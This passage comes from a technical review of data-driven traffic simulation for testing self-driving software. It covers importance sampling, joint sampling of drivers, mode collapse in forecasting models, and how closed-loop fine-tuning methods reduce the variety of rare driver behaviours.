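Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous behaviour more often and then reweighting the runs. The reduction depends on how the developer divides the runs among the modes. The table compares three divisions of 1,000 runs, with the earlier example in the second row. The true rate is 0.354%.

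| Waits | Turns first | Stops halfway | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.19 percentage points |
| 36% | 14% | 50% | 0.11 percentage points |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.07 percentage points |

In the second row, drivers who turn first are sampled half as often as they occur in reality, so each of their rare failures counts almost double, which makes the estimate noisy. The third row has fewer runs with waiting drivers, who never cause a failure, and its estimate is as accurate as one from about 7,000 runs of plain sampling.

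Importance sampling cannot recover a mode that the sampler never draws. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that the method can fail when the sampling distribution does not cover the true one. If a top-k cut-off removes the driver who stops halfway, the weighted estimate converges to 0.054%, no matter how many runs the developer adds.

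When a manoeuvre takes several draws, the weight of a rollout is the product, over those draws, of the true probability divided by the simulated one. Suppose the simulator raises the chance of moving off from 30% to 60%, and the chance of then stopping from 10% to 50%. The driver stops halfway in 30% of runs, each with a weight of (0.3 / 0.6) × (0.1 / 0.5) = 0.1, which recovers the true 3%. But if the simulator doubled the probability of the chosen movement at all 16 draws of a rollout, the weight would be 1/65,536. A few runs with large weights could then dominate the estimate, so the simulator should change the probabilities only at the draws that matter for the manoeuvre.

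Some methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's driving software in a scene where a car cuts in ahead of the truck. They varied the error in the truck's estimate of the car's position, not the behaviour of the car's driver. No collisions occurred in 2,000 ordinary runs, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

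Warner and colleagues then used two targeted methods for 300 runs each. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to choose the errors, caused a collision in 94.6% of runs but tended to repeat the same pattern of errors. A diffusion model trained on the most dangerous cases caused only nine collisions, but its errors were more varied and more probable. Neither figure estimates how often collisions would normally occur, because both methods chose errors in order to cause crashes. Like adaptive stress testing, a search over driver behaviour might find hundreds of versions of one dangerous manoeuvre and miss the others.

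### Changing course and reacting late

A simulated driver's behaviour must also be consistent from one draw to the next. A driver that draws a new intention every half second, independently of the last one, often starts to turn and then brakes. Making the driver keep each plan for longer prevents this but delays its reactions.

Suppose a simulated car follows the test vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. The test vehicle brakes, and the follower brakes equally hard but later. The gap between them shrinks by the speed times the delay.

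| Commitment | Example | Gap lost if the test vehicle brakes just after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Trajeglish | 1.4 m |
| 0.5 s | SMART, TrajTok, Flow-ERD | 6.9 m |
| 2 s | MTR+++ | 27.8 m |

If the test vehicle brakes at a random moment, the average loss is half as large. A follower that stays 20 metres behind would be safe in the first two cases and could hit the test vehicle in the third. That collision would be an artefact of the simulator, like those caused by log replay. But a shorter commitment is not always better, since Wayformer drifted much further from realistic traffic when it replanned ten times a second than when it replanned twice.

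A simulator can separate an agent's decision from its movement, so that the agent keeps its decision while its movement is updated. For example, it could draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each driver and keep it for the whole rollout. A driver waits if the number is below the current probability of waiting. At 70%, drivers with numbers up to 0.70 wait. If the test vehicle speeds up and the probability rises to 85%, drivers with numbers between 0.70 and 0.85 change from going to waiting, and the rest keep their decisions. Drivers change their decisions only when the probability changes, and the share who wait still matches the model's probability. This works while both options are open, but a driver who is already halfway across has to finish the turn or stop.

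### Two drivers choosing at once

Drivers also have to fit together. Suppose two sim agents meet at the left turn, and in reality the turning driver goes first 30% of the time while the oncoming driver slows down. In the other 70%, the turning driver waits and the oncoming driver continues. (The driver who stops halfway is left out here for simplicity.) A model that has learned both drivers' shares perfectly, but samples them separately, produces the following:

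| Outcome | In reality | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Turning driver goes first, oncoming driver slows | 30% | 9% |
| Turning driver waits, oncoming driver continues | 70% | 49% |
| Both go | 0% | 21% |
| Both wait | 0% | 21% |

Forecasting each road user separately often produces trajectories that are reasonable alone but collide when combined, as *M2I* shows. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) describes a related effect in AgentFormer, which forecasts all road users together. AgentFormer often predicted that stationary pedestrians would suddenly start walking at normal speed, although only 5.5% of pedestrians in the data went from standing to walking. The paper attributes this to a training loss that scores each pedestrian separately. With 20 forecasts for each of N people, such a loss treats all 20ᴺ combinations as valid, so it doesn't penalise assigning too many forecasts to an unlikely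 mode.

Short time steps reduce the problem because each draw starts from what everyone did in the previous one. The car in the earlier example either brakes or accelerates from 10 metres per second, and its two possible positions differ by 4 centimetres after a tenth of a second and by a metre after half a second. If two drivers draw conflicting movements, a simulator with tenth-second steps can correct the conflict almost invisibly at the next step. The formula that Wang, Chen and colleagues use for half-second token models multiplies together the road users' probabilities given the past, so the road users' draws are independent within each half second.

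Trajeglish goes further by picking tokens for one road user at a time within each step. In the two-driver example, the model could draw the turning driver's movement first. If that driver goes, the model gives the oncoming driver a high probability of slowing, so combinations of the two drivers' movements can occur in the right proportions.

Real drivers cannot see each other's movements in advance, but Philion and colleagues give reasons why the recordings may still show this kind of coordination. Drivers interact between the recorded instants, and they communicate through eye contact and turn signals, which the recordings generally omit. Events before the recording began can also coordinate their movements.

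Rahmani and colleagues object that this procedure creates an arbitrary asymmetry, since the first road user moves without knowing what the others will do, while later ones know the moves chosen before theirs. With exact probabilities, the order would not matter, because P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B). The order matters when the probabilities are inexact or when something other than the model controls some of the road users, as in a safety test.

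Philion and colleagues tested the second case by letting Trajeglish move one road user per scene while all others repeated their recorded tracks. When this road user came last in the order, its path was closer to the recording and it collided significantly less often than when it came first. When it came first, it behaved like a version of the model that had no information from the same step.

Part of this gain may arise because the replayed cars were originally reacting to the real driver, so their movements reveal something about what that driver did. Live driving software would not provide this information. But a sim agent that moves after the test vehicle would still know how that vehicle will move over the next tenth of a second, so it could react slightly faster than a person could.

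When Trajeglish controlled every agent, using information about other agents' moves in the same time step lowered the collision rate between vehicles. The benefit was clearest when the simulation started from a single recorded instant. With more than four time steps of history, this information mattered much less, because past movements already showed most of the coordination.

### Keeping both orders of passing

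Moving road users together makes their paths compatible, but it doesn't guarantee that a model offers every compatible outcome. In the left-turn example, a model could always let the oncoming driver go first and never produce a conflict. Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, tested whether joint forecasting models keep both orders of passing. They used nuScenes and proceeded as follows:

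1. Find pairs of vehicles that start on separate paths and reach a shared stretch of road within six seconds of each other. Only 351 of 16,756 pairs met these conditions, and 41 of them were in the part of the data used for testing.
2. At each recorded instant, simulate one vehicle speeding up and the other braking, then the reverse, within limits for comfortable driving. An order of passing is feasible if the two don't collide.
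3. Classify each forecast by whether the vehicles rotate clockwise or anticlockwise around each other, which shows who passes first.
4. Count mode collapse whenever a feasible order is missing from all the model's forecasts. Stop once only one order remains feasible.

They compared AgentFormer, which gave five joint forecasts, with two simple models. One assumes that every vehicle keeps its speed and heading. The other, an "oracle", is given the vehicles' actual paths and tries to cover all feasible orders with five forecasts. These are the results for forecasts of six seconds:

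| Model | Most likely forecast has the correct order | Some forecast has the correct order | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% |

Even a perfect model that drew five futures at random would often miss a feasible order, because a feasible order can be very unlikely. It would miss an order with a 30% probability about 17% of the time, and one with a 2% probability about 90% of the time. Hugenholtz and colleagues did not estimate how likely each order was, so the 69.8% does not mean that AgentFormer lost that share of real behaviour.

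AgentFormer's failures to forecast the actual order are stronger evidence. For about two of the 41 pairs, none of its five forecasts had the correct order, even at the last moment when either order was still possible. The constant-velocity model chose the correct order more often than AgentFormer's most likely forecast, so in most of these encounters the vehicles' current speeds were already enough to predict which would go first.

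Measuring distance from the recording would not have revealed these gaps. On average, AgentFormer's closest joint forecast was 2.86 metres from the recording and the oracle's was 3.56 metres, even though the oracle always included the correct order.

Hugenholtz and colleagues also checked for dithering by counting how often the order in the most likely forecast changed during an encounter. They accepted one change, since a change may correct an earlier error. AgentFormer's forecasts changed order at most once for 92.7% of the pairs. In one of the others, the forecast switched to the wrong order for a second and then back. A sim agent that always followed the latest forecast could brake and then accelerate for no reason.

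These forecasts started from recorded positions, and there were only 41 pairs. Hugenholtz and colleagues note that measuring the effect on safety would require a closed-loop simulation in which a planner uses the forecasts. They also tried a second joint model, Categorical Traffic Transformer, but could not reproduce its published results. All its forecasts were identical, so its figures are weak evidence about the method.

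### Discarding rollouts with collisions

Montali and colleagues describe two entries to the 2023 competition that dealt with incompatible paths by filtering out collisions. Collision Avoidance Detour (CAD) drew a complete future for all road users and drew again if it contained a collision, up to a maximum number of attempts. MTR+++ took six possible paths for each road user and searched for a combination without collisions. It used a heuristic search because ten road users have about 60 million combinations, too many to try them all.

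The filters did not give these entries a clear advantage. On the collision part of the realism score, where a higher value means closer agreement with the recordings, CAD scored 0.311 and MTR+++ 0.414, while Wayformer with varied futures scored 0.403 without a filter. CAD moved some road users at a constant velocity, which may explain part of its low score.

Filtering also fails to restore the correct joint behaviour. In the example with two drivers, drawing their actions separately made both go 21% of the time. If the simulator discards these cases and scales up the rest, the turning driver goes first in 11% of cases instead of the real 30%, and both drivers wait in 27%. This removes the collisions but makes the traffic too hesitant.

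Montali and colleagues warn that removing collisions could exclude rare but real behaviour, and they argue that poor driving software should sometimes collide with simulated agents. A filter applied to completed simulated futures may also remove collisions that the test vehicle caused, making its software look safer than it is.

In the left-turn example, a filter that discarded every rollout with a collision would reduce the measured failure rate from 0.354% to zero. The share of drivers who stop halfway would fall only from 3% to 2.7%, because the test vehicle avoids hitting them in 90% of cases. A developer who checked only how often each mode occurs would hardly notice the change. NeuralNDE instead allows some conflicts to happen.

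## Closed-loop training and the loss of rare behaviours

While a filter removes behaviour from finished rollouts, training can remove it from the model itself. This seems to happen mainly in the last stage, which trains the model on its own rollouts.

A model trained only on recordings suffers from distribution shift in a rollout. Token matching exposes it to small errors during training, but adding larger random errors barely improved Trajeglish or SMART on Waymo's data. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, suggest that random errors lead to states the model would rarely reach by itself. They therefore let the model drive during training and correct it in the states it reaches.

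Finding the right correction is difficult. A human expert could say what a driver would do next in each new state, but nobody can ask one about millions of simulated states. The recording shows only what one driver did from one place. If the recorded driver waited at the line and the simulated one is already halfway across, the recording doesn't show what a driver would do next from there.

### Keeping rollouts near the recording

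Zhang and colleagues' solution is to stop rollouts from straying that far. Their method, CAT-K ("closest among top-K"), works as follows:

1. Train a token model on recordings in the usual way.
2. Start a rollout from a recorded scene. At every half-second, list the K most probable tokens for each road user.
3. Move the road user by the token on this list that ends nearest to the recorded next position.
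4. Store as the training target the token in the whole vocabulary that would have ended nearest.
5. Train the network to give the stored targets a higher probability in the states that the rollout reached. Then repeat from step 2 with another scene.

In an invented example, the tokens are multiples of half a metre and K is 3. The recorded driver turns briskly, but the model predicts more hesitation.

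| Half-second | Simulated position | Recorded next position | Three most probable tokens | Token used | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 2.0 m | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 3.0 m |
| 3 | 4.0 m | 7.5 m | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 m | 3.5 m | 3.5 m |

The simulated car falls half a metre behind, and the second target teaches the model to catch up. With K = 1, the car would always follow the model's most probable token. If K covered the whole vocabulary, the rollout would reproduce the tokenised recording.

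Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned SMART with K = 32 and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. On 880 validation scenes, the realism score rose from 0.7581 to 0.7616. When they instead drew rollouts at random from the five most probable tokens, the score fell to 0.6478, and with only the most probable token it fell to 0.6361. In those rollouts, a car may drive straight on while its target still points towards the recorded left turn, so the model learns to swerve. On the test set, the fine-tuned model scored 0.7702 under the 2024 rules. SMART's published score was 0.7591, but it reached 0.7671 without closed-loop training after the researchers tuned its settings, so fine-tuning probably added only about 0.003.

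CAT-K need not change the share of each mode. Every rollout follows its own recording, so 70% of the left-turning drivers in training still wait, 27% turn first and 3% stop halfway. But two features of the method could reduce the variety of simulated behaviour. One is the list of K tokens, which Zhang and colleagues note must cover the recorded mode for CAT-K to work. In the earlier example where braking is spread over 40 improbable tokens, only two of those tokens are in the list when K is 32. If neither brakes as hard as the recorded driver, the simulated car keeps moving and the target becomes an abrupt correction.

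The recovery targets are the other cause of the loss of rare behaviours. Training on them counts every difference from the recording as an error, even when it is ordinary variation. Unusually slow simulated cars will more often be behind their recording than ahead of it, so most of their targets will involve speeding up. The model probably learns to bring unusual speeds back towards typical ones.

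*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own rollouts, without recovery targets. At each step of a rollout, the method draws K movements at random from the model's distribution and uses the one nearest to the recording. The model is then trained to reproduce the whole rollout as if a person had driven it. Because the method needs no fixed list of movements, it also works for diffusion models. The realism score on a small validation sample rose from 0.7653 to 0.7673 with new rollouts throughout training, and to 0.7664 with a single set made at the start.

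Random candidates can miss a rare mode. Suppose a driver's whole decision is one draw, with a 3% chance of stopping halfway. When the recorded driver stopped halfway, 32 candidates would include that choice only 62% of the time. In the remaining cases, the stored demonstration would show a driver who waits or turns. The share of drivers who stop halfway would fall to 1.9% in the new training data, and to 1.4% if the developer trained only on these data and then generated new rollouts. But if the same 3% comes from two draws, a 30% chance of moving off and then a 10% chance of stopping, 32 candidates would include the right choice at the second draw about 97% of the time. A rare manoeuvre made up of fairly common steps is therefore much less likely to be lost than one that depends on a single improbable step.

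Baidu's simulator uses a stricter version of the same idea. According to *Apollo World*, fine-tuning moves every road user by its most probable token and penalises the distance between the resulting path and the recording. To update the probabilities, the method treats each road user as having made the average of its 32 most probable movements, weighted by probability. This penalty can be small when the average is right, even if the probabilities of waiting and turning are wrong. Baidu keeps the original next-token training alongside it, which should limit this error.

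*OPTED* (2026) reports that driving software improved more when its rollouts could diverge freely from the recording than when it used a version of RoaD. The comparison also changed the training targets, which came from a teacher model that could supply an action in any state. Such a teacher can show how a car should drive, but its actions can't be used to estimate how often people hesitate.

### Rewarding a high realism score

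Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct action for each state. The model generates rollouts, a formula gives them rewards, and training makes the movements in high-reward rollouts more probable. SMART-R1 uses the realism score as its reward, and Pei and colleagues subtract 0.77 from it, which is roughly what the model already scores. Movements become more probable if their rollout scores above 0.77 and less probable if it scores below.

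A reward for matching one recording favours the most common mode, as the plain average of likelihoods does. Suppose a rollout earns 1 if the simulated driver does what the recorded one did, and 0 otherwise. Over many recordings of the left turn, the average reward is 0.70 for waiting, 0.27 for turning first and 0.03 for stopping halfway. Training therefore moves probability towards waiting, even if the model started with the correct probabilities.

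Pei and colleagues' penalty for straying from the earlier model limits this. In the simplified example, giving the penalty the same weight as the reward multiplies each original share by e to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares. They become 79% waiting, 20% turning first and 1.7% stopping halfway. The penalty prevents a complete collapse, but stopping halfway still loses over 40% of its original share.

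The real reward is less strict than this, because it gives partial credit for similar speeds and distances. Pei and colleagues chose their penalty weight by realism score, which was highest at 0.04 (0.7740) and lower at 0.004 (0.7732) and 0.4 (0.7724), but these tests do not show which weight best preserved rare behaviour. As evidence of diversity, they illustrate two rollouts of one junction, one cautious and one aggressive. This shows that the model can still produce both behaviours, but not how often.

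Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, explain why distance from the recording is a poor reward. A simulated driver may get into a dangerous situation that the recorded driver never faced, and the realistic response may not be to return abruptly to the recorded path. They also use the realism score, but it applies to all 32 rollouts together and so doesn't show which of them deserve credit. They therefore recalculate it 32 times, leaving out a different rollout each time:

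reward of rollout i = average of the 32 recalculated scores − score without rollout i

Suppose the score is the share of rollouts that agree with the recording. If the recorded driver turned and 10 of the 32 simulated drivers also turn, the score is 10/32, or 0.313. Removing one turning rollout lowers it to 9/31, or 0.290, and removing one waiting rollout raises it to 10/31, or 0.323. A turning rollout therefore contributes +0.022 and a waiting one −0.010. If the recorded driver waited, the signs are reversed.

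When 70% of recorded drivers wait and the model's shares of waiting and turning are already nearly right, the average reward is still about +0.004 for waiting and −0.009 for turning. Leaving out one rollout at a time shows more clearly which rollouts matter, but the bias towards the dominant mode remains. The logarithms in the real score probably weaken this bias. Ahmadi and colleagues also penalise departures from the pretrained model.

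A second version of the model accepts a destination for chosen road users. A developer could use it to simulate a turn that the free-running model no longer produces, but setting a destination does not determine which road user goes first.

### Rewarding traffic that looks real

Another reward comes from a discriminator, the kind of network that Symphony uses to prune unrealistic rollouts. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *DecompGAIL* that training with this reward becomes unstable when there are many road users. A standard discriminator's input includes everything around a driver, so if two neighbouring cars collide, which hardly ever happens in recordings, the driver receives a low reward even for driving normally.

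Guo and colleagues therefore split the discriminator into two parts. One scores how a driver moves relative to the map, and the other scores how the driver moves relative to each neighbour separately. Neither takes account of how the neighbours behave towards one another. Each road user also receives part of the rewards of those nearby, so that it does not drive realistically at their expense. Training still includes imitation of the recordings.

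A discriminator does not compare a rollout with the recording of the same scene. A simulated driver who turns first can earn a high reward where the recorded driver waited, provided that the turn resembles real ones. In theory, this reward even protects less common modes. With a perfect discriminator, the reward for a behaviour is

ln(1 + p/q)

where p is its real share and q its share in the simulation. If 90% of simulated drivers wait when 70% should, waiting earns ln(1 + 0.7/0.9), or 0.58. Turning has a simulated share of 10% and a real one of 30%, so it earns ln(1 + 0.3/0.1), or 1.39. Training then makes turning more common.

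In practice, the discriminator has to estimate these ratios from data with one recording per scene, and the model receives no reward for a behaviour it no longer produces. Zhang and colleagues describe this family of methods as prone to mode collapse.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions depends on which of them comes first. If p is the real share of each behaviour and q the model's share, the two versions are

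forward KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

reverse KL = Σ q ln(q/p)

Suppose 70% of drivers at a junction wait, 29.9% turn and 0.1% leave the road. One model has almost lost the turning mode. Another waits and turns in roughly the right ratio but drives off the road in a fifth of its rollouts.

| Model | Waits | Turns | Leaves the road | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost one mode | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.46 | 0.35 |
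| Both modes, with errors | 56% | 24% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The model with errors scores much better on forward KL, and the model with one mode scores better on reverse KL. Forward KL weights each behaviour by how often real people do it, so it rises sharply when a model almost never turns. Reverse KL weights each behaviour by how often the model does it, so a rare turn adds almost nothing, while frequent road departures add a lot. If the one-mode model never turned, its forward KL would be infinite but its reverse KL would be only about 0.36.

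Ordinary training on recordings minimises forward KL, which is why token models cover many behaviours, including some that no driver would show. Penalising implausible generated rollouts works more like minimising reverse KL. It removes errors efficiently but does little to prevent the loss of a mode. SMART-R1's penalty for moving away from earlier probabilities is also a reverse KL, with the earlier model in place of real drivers. If a 3% mode disappeared entirely and its probability was shared between the others, the penalty would be only ln(1/0.97), or 0.03.

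Both versions are zero only when the model's shares are exactly right, so a perfect network trained perfectly would keep every mode with either one. Hwang and colleagues point out that the reverse version concentrates on dominant modes when the network or its training is imperfect.

### How much variety fine-tuning removed

Hwang and colleagues measured the realism and Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD) of four of these methods on about 1,760 scenes, 4% of Waymo's validation set. Each method started from SMART.

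| Model | Realism score | CPD | Change in CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 0.1655 | |
| SMART with RoaD | 0.7847 | 0.1585 | −4% |
| SMART with RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 0.1510 | −9% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7842 | 0.1491 | −10% |
| SMART with DecompGAIL | 0.7854 | 0.1420 | −14% |

All four methods raised realism by about half a percent and lowered the spread by much more. RoaD, which has no recovery targets, lost less than half as much spread as CAT-K for the same gain in realism. This fits the idea that recovery targets pull unusual but legitimate movements back to the average. DecompGAIL lost the most spread, although its reward does not use the recording of the same scene. The comparison does not include SMART-R1.

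In the left-turn example, the measure would fall by 10% if the share of drivers who turn first dropped from 27% to about 23%. This would be a noticeable distortion but far from a collapse.

CPD barely changes when a model loses the rarest behaviours, even if those behaviours cause most of the test vehicle's failures. In the left turn, two random rollouts are 8.01 metres apart on average after three seconds. If the drivers who stop halfway all waited instead, the distance would be 7.88 metres (−2%), and if they all completed the turn, it would be 8.40 metres (+5%). In either case, the failure rate would drop from 0.354% to about 0.06%.

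The fall in CPD may be partly an improvement, because drift raises CPD and fine-tuning is meant to correct drift. With all four methods, the distance between the recording and the closest rollout fell from 1.32 metres to between 1.26 and 1.30, which fits this explanation. The validity-gated version of CPD could have helped separate the two effects, but Hwang and colleagues report it only for their own model.

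The figures also come from Hwang and colleagues' comparison of their own method with its rivals, on a measure they designed. Their version of DecompGAIL may not match the one Guo and colleagues submitted to the leaderboard. On the official test set, DecompGAIL's closest rollout was farther from the recording than SMART's (1.42 metres against 1.39), but in Hwang and colleagues' tests it was nearer (1.29 against 1.32).

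### Adding entropy to the objective

Hwang and colleagues designed the second training stage of their own model, Flow-ERD, to correct drift without losing variety. ERD stands for entropy-regularised distillation. The starting point is their flow-matching model, and the aim is to reduce the reverse KL between its rollouts and real driving. Nobody can calculate this divergence directly, so they estimate which way to change the model:

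1. The model drives from a recorded start for two seconds in closed loop, replanning every half-second.
2. A frozen copy of the pretrained model indicates how to change the resulting movements so that they look more like recorded driving.
3. Another copy, which keeps training on the model's latest rollouts, indicates how to change them so that they look more like what the model currently does.
4. Training moves the model in the direction given by the frozen copy and away from the direction given by the other.

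If too many simulated drivers wait, the copy trained on rollouts points more strongly towards waiting than the frozen copy does, and the difference pushes the model away from waiting. A rollout does not have to resemble the recording of its scene. But because the frozen copy represents real drivers, the method cannot add a mode that the pretrained model never learned. Each update also covers only two seconds, which is shorter than many yielding manoeuvres.

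To counter the bias towards dominant modes, the researchers subtract a multiple of the rollouts' entropy from the objective:

reverse KL − γ × entropy

This is equivalent to matching a flattened version of the real distribution, in which every probability is raised to the power β = 1/(1 + γ) and then rescaled. Hwang and colleagues call β the temperature. At β = 1 there is no entropy term. In training, they multiply the frozen copy's direction by β.

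A low β would badly distort the left turn. At 0.5, the target share of drivers who stop halfway would be 11% instead of 3%. At 0.99, it would be 3.1%, so the term hardly changes the target for a single decision. Its effect on the measured spread was much larger:

| Model | Realism score | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching model before fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.1858 |
| With RoaD | 0.7856 | 0.1639 |
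| With ERD, β = 1 | 0.7876 | 0.1684 |
| With ERD, β = 0.99 | 0.7869 | 0.1828 |

Without the entropy term, the model lost 9% of its spread, about as much as SMART lost with CAT-K. With the term, it lost under 2%, and realism fell by only 0.0007. The effect may be this large because the flattening applies to whole sequences of 20 movements, where small changes add up, or because even a weak entropy term is enough to offset the tendency to drop modes during training.

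Lowering β from 1 to 0.98 raised CPD by 0.0202, to slightly above its value before fine-tuning. The gain was 0.0189 under the validity-gated measure, so little of the increase came from collisions or road departures. The recordings do not show how much spread is right, so they are not enough to determine whether 0.98 restores lost behaviour or adds too much spread. Hwang and colleagues submitted the version without the entropy term to Waymo's leaderboard because the leaderboard ranks entries by realism, not diversity.

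The extra spread also included different manoeuvres, as the entropy of the test vehicle's manoeuvre types rose steadily as β fell. In the scene where SMART drove straight ahead almost every time, Flow-ERD without the entropy term varied its path more but kept to the same manoeuvres. At β = 0.99, Flow-ERD made occasional U-turns again. This change in manoeuvres is better evidence of restored modes than CPD, but the data don't show how often real drivers would make a U-turn there.

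### Evidence from other groups

Closed-loop training appears to have increased variety in one experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues applied CAT-K to a mixture model with 16 components that controlled only the recording vehicle. Before fine-tuning, the model's most likely path was on average 1.36 metres from the recorded path, and the closest of 32 random rollouts was 1.35 metres away, so the rollouts must have been almost identical. After fine-tuning, the figures were 1.31 and 0.69 metres. This model had little variety to lose, whereas SMART starts with much more.

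Wang, Xiang and colleagues provide an indirect check for SMART itself. In their tests, CAT-K brought the average rollout closer to the recording, from 4.00 to 3.88 metres, but the closest rollout moved slightly farther away, from 1.96 to 1.99 metres. The gap between the two shrank by 7%, which suggests that the rollouts had become more alike.

The collision counts also give reason to doubt that drift correction fully explains why fine-tuning made the traffic less varied. Fine-tuning SMART with CAT-K reduced the collision rate from 5.5% to 4.7% among the road users that Waymo scores, but the rate rose from 3.13% to 3.41% among all moving road users. Traffic-rule violations fell slightly, and road departures barely changed. If fine-tuning had reduced variety mainly by removing errors, these rates would probably have fallen more clearly, although they don't capture milder drift.

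Wang, Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of the next-token distribution before and after training their model, R1Sim, with reinforcement learning. Their reward favours avoiding collisions and staying near the recording. Entropy fell substantially, and the difference between easy and hard scenes shrank. They interpret this as a sign that the model had resolved its uncertainty in difficult scenes, and they describe its behaviour as diverse. But they also associate high entropy with complex situations in which drivers have several plausible options, so lower entropy there could mean that the model produces fewer absurd movements, fewer of the plausible options, or both.

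Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of R1Sim's training with a left turn. Before training, the simulated driver accelerated to get through the traffic and hit an oncoming car. After training, the driver slowed down and yielded. This behaviour is safer and more rational, as they say, but some real drivers do misjudge such gaps, and a reward that penalises every collision does not distinguish their mistakes from the model's own errors.

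## Tests that do without human-like variety

Rare behaviours are hard to keep in a traffic model, so a developer may reasonably ask whether a safety test needs them in the right proportions. Crash tests of car bodies do not depend on how often each type of crash happens on the road.

### Testing against any foreseeable act

Worst-case testing checks whether driving software copes with everything a road user might foreseeably do. Software that hits one in ten of the drivers who stop halfway through a left turn fails the test, whether such drivers make up 3% of real traffic or 1.5%. The tests therefore need coverage, meaning that each relevant behaviour appears at least once, but they do not need realistic frequencies.

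Ordinary traffic models provide poor coverage of danger because nearly all their training data are uneventful. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, built a generator to fill this gap, partly at the Canadian self-driving company Waabi. It works as follows:

1. Train a model with a hidden code for each road user, as in TrafficSim, on a mixture of ordinary and dangerous driving.
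2. Freeze this model, and train a flow-matching network to turn its usual codes into codes of dangerous futures.
3. To generate a scene, draw a usual code, pass it through the network and decode the result. Stopping partway gives a milder scene.

The researchers found about 500 dangerous scenes with abrupt cut-ins and hard braking in real driving logs. They added about 10,000 simulated scenes in which a rule-based car cuts in or brakes hard. They kept a fifth of the real scenes for testing and counted a near miss whenever the time to collision with the vehicle ahead fell below three seconds.

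| Method | Scenes with a near miss | Road users that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Model with hidden codes only | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| Same model, trained only on dangerous scenes | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| STRIVE, which searches for codes that cause collisions | 30.2% | 7.0% |
| Codes moved by flow matching | 45.8% | 1.6% |

The ordinary model produced a near miss in under a quarter of scenes, although something dangerous had happened in all of them in real life. STRIVE found more danger, but largely by making road users crash. Gong and colleagues object that real road users are not adversaries and that such methods neglect the challenge of near misses. The flow-matching version produced the most near misses and few collisions. However, the test set has only about 100 scenes, and the near-miss measure is based on the vehicle ahead, so it is of little use for assessing a driver who turns across the test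 vehicle's path. The generator's coverage also depends on its examples, and the simulated ones contain only two manoeuvres.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, put the adversary back but restrain it. Their network generates accelerations and turning rates for all vehicles in a single pass. The system then ranks the vehicles by how soon they could collide, selects the riskiest, and adjusts their movements to reduce this sum:

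Σ (distance from each selected vehicle to the nearest unselected one, at each step)

Li and colleagues add a second term that penalises any part of a vehicle that leaves the road, because vehicles that swerve or leave the road can produce many collisions of "limited value for safety evaluation". They report that their method generates more realistic traffic on nuScenes than earlier generators, creates dangerous situations about as well, and takes much less computing time.

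But the sum rewards closeness whatever its cause. In the left-turn example, it could as easily produce a driver who accelerates towards the test vehicle as one who loses their nerve. The road penalty does not distinguish between these drivers, since both stay on the road.

The main objection to worst-case testing is that it can measure how often the vehicle fails against a given behaviour, but not how often people behave that way. Without those frequencies, a developer cannot estimate risk and may even choose the wrong software, for example by rejecting a version that is much better with hesitant drivers because it is worse with drivers who deliberately steer at it.

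| What the other driver does | Share of drivers | Version A fails | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway through the turn | 3% | 10% | 2% |
| Steers at the test vehicle on purpose | 1 in a million | 20% | 60% |
| Average over the two tests | | 15% | 31% |
| Failures in real traffic | | 0.30% | 0.06% |

Version B looks twice as bad in the tests and is five times safer on the road.

Some tests are also impossible to pass at a normal speed. A test vehicle that approaches at 50 kilometres per hour, needs half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared takes 19 metres to stop. If the oncoming driver turns when the vehicle is 15 metres away, it hits them at about 29 kilometres per hour, however good its software. It could pass by approaching every such junction at 43 kilometres per hour, or at 29 if the driver turned when it was 8 metres away. Whether that caution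 is worthwhile depends on how often people turn so late. It also has drawbacks, such as frustrating the drivers behind, that a test made only of emergencies does not measure.

Defenders can rightly answer that "foreseeable" already excludes absurd cases, but calling an act foreseeable is itself a rough judgement of how often people do it. That judgement needs much less precision than an estimate of risk. A developer who wants to test every behaviour more common than one in a million encounters needs to know only whether a behaviour is above or below that threshold, so an error by a factor of two matters only near it. Earlier researchers cited by Li and colleagues went further and built libraries of test scenes chosen both for their difficulty and for how often vehicles meet them.

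### Traffic that follows rules

Rule-based traffic takes little compute, an engineer can find out exactly why a car braked, and its cars don't drift into states that nobody has seen before. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* measures how much realism is lost by using it. The paper converts Waymo's recorded scenes into SUMO road networks, guesses a route for each vehicle and runs every scene 32 times.

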